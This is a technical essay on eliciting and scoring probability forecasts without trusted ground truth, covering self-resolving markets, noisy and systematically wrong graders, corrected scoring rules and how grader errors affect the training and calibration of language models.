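Karger and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Waggoner and Chen that paying forecasters for agreement elicits what they know in common. They avoid this result in their formal model by assuming that forecasters start with no shared view of the answer. In practice, their remedy is large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can safely use it.

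Bias is harder to remove, because a forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic scores better by predicting its optimistic forecast than by reporting a less optimistic one. Friends on opposite teams can also agree on answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous and comparing each forecaster with several other teams.

They tested the incentive with 1,284 online participants, who forecast quantities such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices for a date less than four weeks away. They promised one group prizes for being close to the outcomes and another group prizes for being close to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in an earlier tournament. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the median standardized errors (lower is better) were −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for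 the group scored on the superforecasters' forecasts and −0.34 for the control group.

The first two groups did not differ significantly on that measure and spent similar amounts of time on the survey. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes participants considered possible, the group scored on outcomes did better (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

This experiment did not test the difficult case, because the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth (2024)* therefore describes it as closer to scoring against a proxy than to mutual prediction.

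In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen highly accurate forecasters to predict how pandemic policies would affect US deaths. Each team predicted the other's forecasts, and the two teams' forecasts converged. Because the scoring rewarded agreement, this convergence is weak evidence that the forecasts were right.

### Markets that supply their own answer

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, address the loss of private information by scoring traders against someone who has seen their forecasts. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a new probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast, f, replaces the outcome. A trader who moved the forecast from r₀ to r receives

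f · ln(r/r₀) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − r₀)).

This is the improvement in the logarithmic score, averaged as if the event had probability f.

The last few traders get a flat fee instead, because too few people reported after them. Nobody knows in advance who those traders will be. If the market has a 1% chance of closing after each report and the last ten traders get the fee, each trader has about a 90% chance of being scored.

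The trader whose clue is right 80% of the time reports 0.8, and one more trader then combines her report with a second, equally reliable clue. The final forecast will be 0.94 if the clues agree and 0.50 if they don't. She puts the probability that they agree at 0.68, so she expects a final forecast of 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80 on average, which matches her own belief. When the other forecaster couldn't see her report, she expected 0.61.

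Because later traders see her report, she can also mislead them. Suppose the market opened at 0.5 and she reports 0.95, as if she had stronger evidence. If the next trader believes her, the final forecast averages about 0.94, and her expected payment is 0.45 instead of 0.19 for honesty. Her influence shrinks as more traders with independent clues report after her. With six such traders, the same lie earns only 0.17. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best if enough traders follow, provided that everyone expects the others to be honest. More traders are needed when individual clues are weak or when the clues a trader might receive differ only slightly.

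The proof assumes that traders are fully rational, share the same starting beliefs and hold evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. Real traders often rely on the same sources. If they all trust a flawed report, a trader who knows about the flaw but can't convince the others expects the final forecast to repeat the error, so she expects to lose money by correcting it.

Other equilibria remain even under these assumptions. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody after the first trader earns anything, so traders have less reason to do this than to report honestly. But everyone could instead swap the meanings of yes and no, reporting 0.2 when they believe 0.8. If the market opens at 0.5, they earn exactly as much this way as by reporting honestly. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such equilibria implausible, and they list tests with real participants as the most important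 next step. An operator can also make the last forecasts more reliable by getting them from people it trusts.

### Crowd forecasts as answer keys

Developers of language models face the same delay when they evaluate forecasts. Paleka and colleagues write that waiting for questions to resolve is ideal but too slow for comparing new models. A benchmark could instead score a model's forecasts on unresolved questions against the current forecast of a prediction market or a group of people.

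If a benchmark treats the crowd's forecast as the event's true probability, a model that repeats that forecast gets the best expected Brier score, even if the crowd is wrong. For example, if the crowd forecasts 0.3 and a better-informed model correctly forecasts 0.1, the model's expected score is 0.04 worse than if it had copied the crowd.

Scoring against a later crowd forecast helps if the crowd has learned something since the original forecast. If the crowd moves from 0.3 to 0.2, a model that forecast 0.1 and a model that copied the crowd's earlier 0.3 score the same. The better-informed model scores better only if the crowd moves more than halfway towards that model's forecast. This method assumes that later forecasts are closer to the truth on average, and that the crowd eventually finds the evidence the model already has. When the crowd forecast is a market price, the model also loses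 points for not sharing the market's bias towards 50%.

Copying may not require a deliberate strategy. Paleka and colleagues point out that human forecasts can appear in a model's training data or search results. Since May 2023, for example, people on Manifold had been betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning. A model that has read such a page can match the crowd without any forecasting skill.

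A benchmark can treat crowd-based scores as provisional and replace them once questions resolve. This corrects the final ranking, but developers who use the provisional scores to choose which model to release will still favour models that agree with the crowd.

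## Graders that err at random

A payer who won't wait for a trusted verdict can use a cheap grader that is sometimes wrong. In the simplest case, the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on its length, wording or stated confidence. The grader accepts a wrong answer with probability a, its false acceptance rate, and rejects a correct one with probability b, its false rejection rate.

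Suppose a forecaster believes its answer is correct with probability p. The chance of a favourable verdict is

(1 − b) · p + a · (1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b) · p.

If the payer applies a strictly proper rule to the verdict, the forecaster's best report is this chance. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, it equals 0.05 + 0.8p, so a forecaster that believes 0.9 reports 0.77, and one that believes 0.2 reports 0.21. The report equals the belief only when the belief is a/(a + b) = 0.25. Every other report is a fifth closer to 0.25 than the belief is, and all reports lie between 0.05 and 0.85.

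A calibration check that uses the same grader will miss this underconfidence. The grader accepts 77% of the answers given with 0.77 confidence, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, even though 90% of those answers are correct.

A user who gains 1 by acting on a correct answer and loses 4 by acting on a wrong one should act when the chance of a correct answer is above 0.8. Under this grader, reports exceed 0.8 only for beliefs above 0.94, so she ignores answers that are 90% likely to be correct, each of which would have gained her 0.5 on average. If b is 0.2 or more, no report can exceed 0.8 and she never acts. A lenient grader can make her act when she shouldn't. With a = 0.3 and b = 0, a belief of 0.75 becomes a report of 0.825, and she acts on an answer that loses her 0.25 on average.

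A user who knows both rates can undo the distortion by subtracting a from the report and dividing by 1 − a − b, which turns 0.77 back into 0.9. But the forecaster still has less incentive to work. In the earlier example, an hour of reading raised a forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.16. With these verdicts, the same hour raises it by only 0.10, because the grader's errors multiply the gain by (1 − a − b)².

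### Correcting the score

The payer can instead change the payments so that the belief itself is the best report. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapt a method from machine learning, where researchers use it to train on mislabelled data. Let T(r, 1) be the payment for a report r when the grader accepts the answer, and T(r, 0) the payment when it rejects it. The payer wants a correct answer to earn S(r, 1) on average and a wrong one S(r, 0):

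(1 − b) · T(r, 1) + b · T(r, 0) = S(r, 1)

a · T(r, 1) + (1 − a) · T(r, 0) = S(r, 0).

These are two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

T(r, 1) = [(1 − a) · S(r, 1) − b · S(r, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

T(r, 0) = [(1 − b) · S(r, 0) − a · S(r, 1)] / (1 − a − b).

Under the Brier rule, a report of 0.9 scores 0.99 if the answer is correct and 0.19 if it is wrong. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, the corrected scores are 1.14 after an acceptance and 0.14 after a rejection. A correct answer then averages 0.85 × 1.14 + 0.15 × 0.14 = 0.99, and a wrong one averages 0.05 × 1.14 + 0.95 × 0.14 = 0.19, the same as with a perfect grader. A forecaster that believes the answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct therefore expects a score of 0.91 from reporting 0.9, but only 0.89 from reporting 0.77.

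The forecaster doesn't need to know the error rates if it trusts the payer to have them right. But the correction makes payments noisier. It divides the gap between the two payments by 1 − a − b, which multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − a − b)². The table shows the effect for a forecaster that honestly reports 0.9. The last column gives the number of graded answers the payer needs to measure the forecaster's average score as precisely as it could with one perfectly graded answer.

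| a | b | Standard deviation of the corrected score | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.97 | 68 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 3.99 | 276 |

When a + b = 1, the grader is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a correct one, and its errors cannot be corrected for. If a + b > 1, the verdicts are informative again, because the payer can reverse them.

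### When the payer has the rates wrong

Suppose the payer corrects with assumed rates a′ and b′ while the true ones are a and b. The forecaster's best report is then

[a − a′ + (1 − a − b) · p] / (1 − a′ − b′),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the scale. The true rates in the table are 0.05 and 0.15.

| Assumed a′ | Assumed b′ | Report for a belief of 0.9 | Report for a belief of 0.2 |
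|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 (no correction) | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Overestimating the error rates is more dangerous than underestimating them. In the last row, every forecaster with a belief of 0.875 or more does best by reporting 1. The problem is worse under the logarithmic rule, where the expected payment for a belief of 0.9 grows without limit as the report approaches 1.

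The payer can estimate the error rates from trusted checks, or sometimes from agreement between graders. Suppose three graders with the same error rates judge the same answers, 60% of which are correct, and make their mistakes independently. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, each grader accepts 53% of the answers, any two both accept 43.5%, and all three accept 36.9%. Liu and Chen prove that three such figures determine both error rates and the share of correct answers, if the payer also knows whether that share is above one half. Without that knowledge, the same figures would also fit a case in which "correct" and "wrong" are swapped.

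The weak point of this method is its assumption that graders err independently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grader errors in language-model training, cites a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes. Graders that make the same mistakes agree more often, so the method would overestimate their accuracy.

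### Observation error in weather forecasting

Meteorologists face the same problem with pilots' reports of icing and with tornado sightings. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that proper scores then favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth, and that the scores change with the quality of the observations. In the running example, honest reports of 0.9 score 0.91 on average against the truth but only 0.81 against the verdicts. A weather service would therefore appear to lose skill if it switched to worse observers and to gain skill if its observers improved, even if its forecasting stayed the same.

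Ferro's error-corrected scores must equal the clean score on average, whichever outcome is true. For a yes-or-no event, this requirement gives the same pair of equations as before, and so the same scores. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* suggests taking the error rates from more reliable "gold standard" observations or from expert opinion.

The correction also works for measured quantities. Suppose an instrument adds random error with variance ω² to the true temperature, and a forecaster gives a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Apart from a constant, the logarithmic loss against the observation y is ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The instrument's error adds ω² to the expected squared difference, so Ferro subtracts it:

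ln σ + [(y − μ)² − ω²] / (2σ²).

Without the subtraction, a forecaster scores best by stating too wide a spread. If the true temperature varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the best standard deviation to report is √5, or about 2.24 degrees. Bessac and Naveau (2021) illustrate in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* that an evaluator who compares a perfect forecast with noisy observations can mistake it for one that is too narrow. They note that the effect can be stronger at short range, where the forecast's own error is small.

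Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, propose averaging the clean score over the values the truth might have had, given the observation. The result has the same mean as Ferro's correction and a variance that is never larger, but the evaluator must also know how the truth is distributed.

That works for judging forecasts against a known distribution, but it can lead a forecaster who knows more than the evaluator to misreport. Suppose the evaluator knows only that 60% of answers are correct. It puts the chance of a correct answer at 0.96 after an acceptance and 0.19 after a rejection. A forecaster who believes an answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct expects it to be accepted with probability 0.77. It therefore expects the evaluator's figure to average 0.77 × 0.96 + 0.23 × 0.19 = 0.78, so its best report is 0.78 instead of 0.9.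 Ferro's correction avoids this problem because it holds separately for correct and wrong answers.

An evaluator who doesn't know the error rates can still repeat a comparison with different observations. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts against both weather station observations and ECMWF's own estimate of the state of the atmosphere. Against ECMWF's estimate, the AI model WeatherNext2 improved on the physics-based forecasts' Brier score by 24% for record heat 72 hours ahead. The AI models also scored better against the station observations.

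### Random errors when training on correctness

Most research on faulty graders in language-model training concerns models that are rewarded for correct answers and state no confidence. Suppose the grader accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b. If the reward is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, correct answers receive 1 − b on average and wrong answers receive a. The difference is 1 − a − b, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. As long as it is positive, the answer most likely to be correct still receives the highest average reward, so training moves in the right direction, but with a weaker signal.

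In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use an idealised model of GRPO to predict how random errors affect learning. If a + b is below 1, the errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. If a + b is exactly 1, the language model learns nothing, and above 1 it learns to give wrong answers. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with about 10,000 Python problems and artificial errors in the verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

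| a | b | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The third and fourth rows have the same gap, yet false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the verdicts, s, can explain this, because it makes the speed of learning proportional to (1 − a − b)/s. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the grader in the third row rejects nearly everything, so s is small and the formula predicts learning more than twice as fast as in the fourth. On problems that the model usually solves, it predicts faster learning in the fourth row. Training lasted only two passes through the data, too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

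In other experiments, training tolerated more grading errors. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of maths questions, which makes the gap 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the verdicts were correct.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. Training with correct verdicts raised that share from 0.49 to 0.89. When they reversed all the verdicts in a randomly chosen 20% of groups, the result was within 1 percentage point of that. It was about 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The numerical estimates are rough; at 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

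Reversing verdicts on individual answers did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points across two models, though each result rests on one or two runs. When the grader reverses a whole group, every adjustment changes sign, so a wrong adjustment on one occasion cancels a right one on another. Errors on individual answers can give different rewards to equally good answers. If all eight answers in a group are correct and the grader rejects one, GRPO pushes that answer down by 2.6 standard deviations and the other seven up by 0.4. These errors average out over many groups, but they add noise to every training step.

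### Exceptions to the rule

Learning can fail even when the gap is positive. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in experiments by Lv and colleagues when 30% of verdicts were wrong, although the gap was 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes, left out a common limit on the size of each update, and penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. In a short test, adding the limit recovered about 6 points.

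Rad and colleagues show that when training penalizes drifting from the original model, it settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to that model. A noisier grader weakens the pull of the reward, which lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of training, and longer training cannot recover the lost accuracy.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with entirely random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct ones, although in theory random rewards should not have helped. Gupta and Joshi describe three explanations, one of which is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 55% of them, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains largely vanished on a newer test. This casts some doubt on the tolerance of grader errors that Lv and colleagues found, since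 they used the same benchmark and a related model. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

All of these experiments concern errors that the model can't predict. They don't test predictable errors, such as an answer key that is wrong in the same way every time or a grader that is always fooled by a certain phrase.

### Right answers, wrong confidence

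These studies mostly measure accuracy, and tolerance there doesn't carry over to confidence. Take the reward of Damani and colleagues, a point for a correct answer plus the Brier term, and replace the outcome with the verdict. If q = a + (1 − a − b) · p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward is

q² − (r − q)².

When a + b is below 1, q rises with p, so the model still does best to give the answer most likely to be correct, but its best confidence is q rather than p. Plesner and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy with 20% of verdicts reversed, yet at that level the best confidence is 0.8 for an answer that is certain to be correct and 0.2 for one that is certain to be wrong. Longer training can make up for slower learning of the answers, but it only brings the stated confidence closer to q.

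The surrogate correction matters when the reward scores a reported confidence, and hardly at all when it scores only correctness. For a plain correctness reward, the correction replaces the verdict z with (z − a)/(1 − a − b), which shifts and stretches every reward in the group equally. GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the mean and the stretch when it divides by the standard deviation, so the correction has no effect. Gupta and Joshi note that two published methods for correcting random errors therefore apply their corrections after this normalization. When the reward scores confidence, the size of the change depends on the report, so the correction moves the best report from q back to p.

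### Random verdicts and overconfidence

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate error in confidence. Bereket and Leskovec found that it pushes forecasts of random outcomes to extremes. A grader that makes random mistakes creates the same conditions, because even an event that was certain to happen can get either verdict.

Suppose a group of forecasts clusters around 0.7 and the model earns the logarithmic score. Small differences between the forecasts change the reward 2.3 times as much if the verdict is no as they do if it is yes. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation within the group removes this contrast, and with it much of the extra penalty for overconfidence. As the forecasts rise, the contrast grows and the division removes more of the penalty.

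Bereket and Leskovec saw a similar bias in calculations with the Brier score and suspected that it affects strictly proper rules in general. Their suspicion is correct for large groups of tightly clustered forecasts. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, a small increase in a report r gains (1 − r)/r times as much on a yes as it loses on a no, so at 0.7 the loss is always about 2.3 times the gain.

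Besides being poorly calibrated, forecasts that all sit at one end of the scale don't distinguish a likely event from a nearly certain one. In the simulation, the chance that a randomly chosen yes case had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no case (counting ties as half) fell from 0.82 to 0.75. Two other popular training methods, PPO and RLOO, don't divide by the standard deviation, and both gave calibration errors of 0.005 or less in the simulation.

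The grader's errors shrink reports and the division makes them overconfident, but the two effects don't cancel. Suppose a grader with a = 0.05 and b = 0.15 settles forecasting questions, and all the forecasts in a group share its verdict. For events with a true probability of 0.9, training without the division leads to reports of 0.77. With the division, the target for reports that cluster at 0.77 is 0.92. An event with a true probability of 0.52 gets a yes verdict only 47% of the time, so the division drives its forecasts towards zero. If a developer drops the division, reports for the first group of events return to 0.77, and the developer still has to correct the score or convert the reports to reach 0.9.

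## What automated graders get wrong

The corrections for random errors assume that the same two rates, a and b, hold for every answer, which is true of few real graders. A program that compares answers with a key may accept nearly every correct whole number but reject many correct formulas. An error is *systematic* if its probability depends on something about the question or the answer besides whether the answer is correct.

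Suppose a grader never accepts a wrong answer, but rejects 2% of correct answers that are plain numbers and 40% of those that are formulas. If the two kinds are equally common, the payer measures an average false rejection rate of 21% and corrects the scores for it. A forecaster who gives a formula a 0.9 chance of being correct does best to report 0.6 × 0.9/0.79 = 0.68. For a number, the same calculation gives 0.98 × 0.9/0.79 = 1.12, so the best report is 1. Without the correction, the best reports would have been 0.54 and 0.88. Even though the average rate is exactly right, the correction leaves the reports too low for formulas and makes them too high for numbers.

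Using separate error rates for numbers and formulas would solve this, but it requires knowing which features matter and having enough trusted verdicts for each. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of rates from a small calibration set and leaves rates that vary with the question to future work. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, and a correction for random errors failed even with the true error rates.

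### Measured error rates

The table gives rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from several studies. A rubric is a list of criteria that a response should meet. The rubric studies treated the verdicts of a panel of leading models as correct. The wrong answers used to test the reward model were artificial.

| Grader | Task | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
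| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Maths | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak language-model judge | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak language-model judge | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular maths checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. That share fell to 78% on a harder dataset and below 60% on general science. The rejected answers typically used different units from the key, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours", or an equivalent expression. In an example from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6).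 The key had √6P/18, which is equal, but the grader gave no credit.

Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers wrongly rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because only those models solved the problems with complicated answers. A false rejection rate measured at the start of training can therefore be too low by the end.

A checker's settings also affect its accuracy. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common maths checkers were given the same set of correct answers, rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

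Tests of computer programs tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a wrong program can pass if the tests never try the inputs on which it fails. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, by a factor of 80, measured success rates fell by up to 29%. On another benchmark, MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these accepted programs were wrong, so the extended tests had also rejected correct programs. Tests that language models wrote to close such gaps were worse, and 61.9% of them rejected a known correct solution.

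Language-model judges lean towards accepting answers, especially when they have no answer key. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed from one run to the next. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) rose from 0.645 without a reference answer to 0.919 with one. Part of that gain came from the test's correct answers repeating the reference, which made them easy to recognise. When a task has many acceptable answers, such as writing a summary, a single reference can lead the judge to reject correct sentences.

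Asking an automated grader how confident it is can be a poor way to find its mistakes. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), seven language models graded students' science answers. Average accuracy was between 69% and 78%, depending on the dataset and model size, but 86% of the confidences, either stated by the models or computed from their output probabilities, were above 0.8. The stated confidences separated right verdicts from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

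Adding judges helps less than it could because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one grading model made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The median verdict of the three did not beat the most accurate single judge on any dataset, although the paper chose that judge after seeing the results.

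### How a grader can reverse a comparison

Developers often adjust a model's stated confidence after training. They try several rules for converting it into a better probability and keep the one with the best Brier score. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that a faulty grader can lead developers to keep the wrong rule.

Feng and colleagues had two language models answer short factual questions and state a probability that each answer was correct. The grader was exact match, which accepts an answer only if its wording is identical to a listed reference. They used its grades to fit the candidate rules and to choose one for each combination of model and dataset. The chosen rule was an adjusted confidence in four of the six combinations and a constant, which gives every answer the same probability, in the other two.

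They fixed these choices before human annotators labelled the answers to 90 further questions. The annotators judged 141 answers correct or incorrect, and nearly all the others were refusals. Feng and colleagues later repeated the study with new questions, this time choosing one rule for all the answers. The table shows the Brier loss of the chosen rules minus that of the model's raw confidence, so a negative number means the chosen rules did better.

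| Answers | Exact match | Human labels | 95% interval for human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study (141) | −0.239 | +0.103 | 0.033 to 0.166 |
| New questions (144) | −0.121 | +0.017 | −0.031 to 0.060 |

In the original study, the chosen rules looked much better than raw confidence but were clearly worse. Under these rules, a product that showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would have shown 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and filtered out only 8 more wrong ones. On the new questions, the true difference between the rules and raw confidence was small and could have been zero. Counting refusals as wrong answers raises the difference to 0.051, with an interval that excludes zero.

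The reversal follows from simple algebra. Let two rules give the same answer the confidences r₁ and r₂. The difference between their Brier losses is (r₁ − y)² − (r₂ − y)² if the grader is right. If the verdict is z instead of y, the difference changes by

−2(r₁ − r₂)(z − y).

A grading error changes the difference between the two rules' losses in proportion to the gap between their confidences in that answer. In one case, the adjusted confidence was 0.72, the raw confidence was 1, and exact-match grading marked a correct answer wrong. The adjusted rule's loss is 0.08 higher than the raw rule's with the right label, but 0.48 lower with the wrong one. That change of 0.56 is twice the 0.28 gap between the confidences.

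Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so every error favoured whichever rule was less confident in the answer. These errors moved the comparison by 0.342. The formula implies that the chosen rules' confidence in the 48 wrongly rejected answers was, on average, about 0.50 lower than the models' stated confidence.

Correcting for the 42% false rejection rate would make the grader's average error on correct answers zero. But the comparison of the two rules would be correct only if the average difference in their confidence were the same for correct answers that exact match accepted as for those it rejected. This condition fails if a rule gives low confidence mainly to answers with unusual wording.

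Language-model judges can score the same answer differently each time. Averaging repeated runs reduces this random variation but not the systematic error. Feng and colleagues checked 48 combinations of rule pairs and groups of answers. The systematic errors of a judge using a five-point scale pushed towards the wrong rule in 29 of them, compared with 4 for a judge that only picked a type of error from a list. In one group where the five-point judge always chose the wrong rule, the researchers shuffled its errors among similar answers. The wrong rule was then chosen only 8% of the time, although the errors were just as large.

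FactForm, an automated grader, accepts answers that match a reference and checks the rest against a note drawn from Wikipedia. A language model writes the note without seeing the answer. On new questions, FactForm's average error on correct answers was 0.08, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for language-model judges that saw only the references. These judges were too strict because they rejected correct answers missing from the reference lists, whereas language-model judges are usually too lenient. FactForm was no better than they were at spotting wrong answers. It chose the best confidence rule on the data used to develop it, but on new data it chose one slightly worse than the best, as did most of the older graders.

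### Answer keys that are wrong

A grader that compares answers with the key perfectly can still grade them wrongly if the key contains mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of worked maths solutions.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and the grader makes no other errors. If a model answers half the questions correctly, the grader rejects 2.5% of its answers because the key is wrong and 50% because the answer is wrong, so bad keys cause about one rejection in twenty. If the model answers 98% correctly, those figures are 4.9% and 2%, so bad keys cause most of the rejections.

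Leading models have reached this stage in parts of physics. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. The specialists then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and in every such case the model's answer was correct. Its final score after these corrections was 49 out of 50.

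Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to review apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors, they attributed 194 to flawed questions or answer keys, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. On one benchmark, PRISM-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 13% to 95% after they removed flawed questions and replaced the grader. If a model had stated 95% confidence in every answer, the original grades would have made it look severely overconfident.

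On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. Such a review can find correct answers that the grader rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted. If the model makes the same mistake as the answer key, the grader accepts the answer and the physicists don't review the question.

### Questions on which experts disagree

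Some questions have no single correct answer because they leave something out. One physics problem in the audit required an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the two answers differ by a factor of four. The reviewers fixed it by adding the missing formula. Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers partly to avoid errors by a language-model judge, but after the final runs they still found two problems with unclear conventions.

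Other disagreements remain even when the wording is careful. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked the same Thai bar exam answer and gave it 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that the candidate had omitted the decisive section of the law. Three language models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The models' close agreement doesn't show that they were right, because there is no agreed mark to compare theirs with.

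When experts disagree, the best report depends on how the payer turns their opinions into a verdict. Suppose 70% of experts would answer yes. If the payer asks one expert at random, the best report is 0.7. If three random experts vote, the majority says yes 78% of the time, so the best report is 0.78. With nine experts it is 0.90, and with a very large panel it approaches 1. A larger panel makes the verdict more stable, but the forecast then shows less of the disagreement among experts.

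Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, showed that calibrating a model to majority labels can worsen its calibration against individual annotators' labels. They used artificial data in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases. To the majority labels they fitted temperature scaling, a standard method that makes all of a model's confidences more or less extreme. Calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% measured against those labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% measured against the label of a randomly chosen annotator.

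They then fitted adjustments to the full spread of opinions on four datasets, two with real annotators and two with simulated medical ones. Their best method cut the error against a random annotator by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting to one randomly chosen opinion per case worked about as well, so a payer who wants forecasts to reflect disagreement doesn't need a panel for every question.

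The share of experts who would choose a label may still be the wrong target. A patient with a suspicious mole wants to know the chance that a biopsy would find cancer, which can differ from the share of dermatologists who would call the mole cancerous.

### Resolving forecasting questions automatically

Forecasting questions need a grader too, to find out what happened. For the 1,499 questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, three copies of an AI agent based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, another agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 also gave a verdict.

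An expert forecaster spent an average of 13 minutes checking each of 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. The agents had recorded one yes as a no and one no as a yes. They had also settled two questions that they should have annulled because the required data did not exist. The paper estimates an overall error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

In the difficult cases, direct evidence was hard to find, and some agents relied on weaker evidence. One question asked whether OFAC, the US sanctions office, would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under certain orders. News reports might not mention such an addition, and the agents have difficulty using databases that require a search form. The Gemini agents got this question wrong because they treated the lack of reports as evidence that the names had not been added. Another question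 asked whether the US transport department would list certain road-safety grants on its website during a given period. Gemini settled the question using the current page's update date, which fell within the period. Opus either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page.

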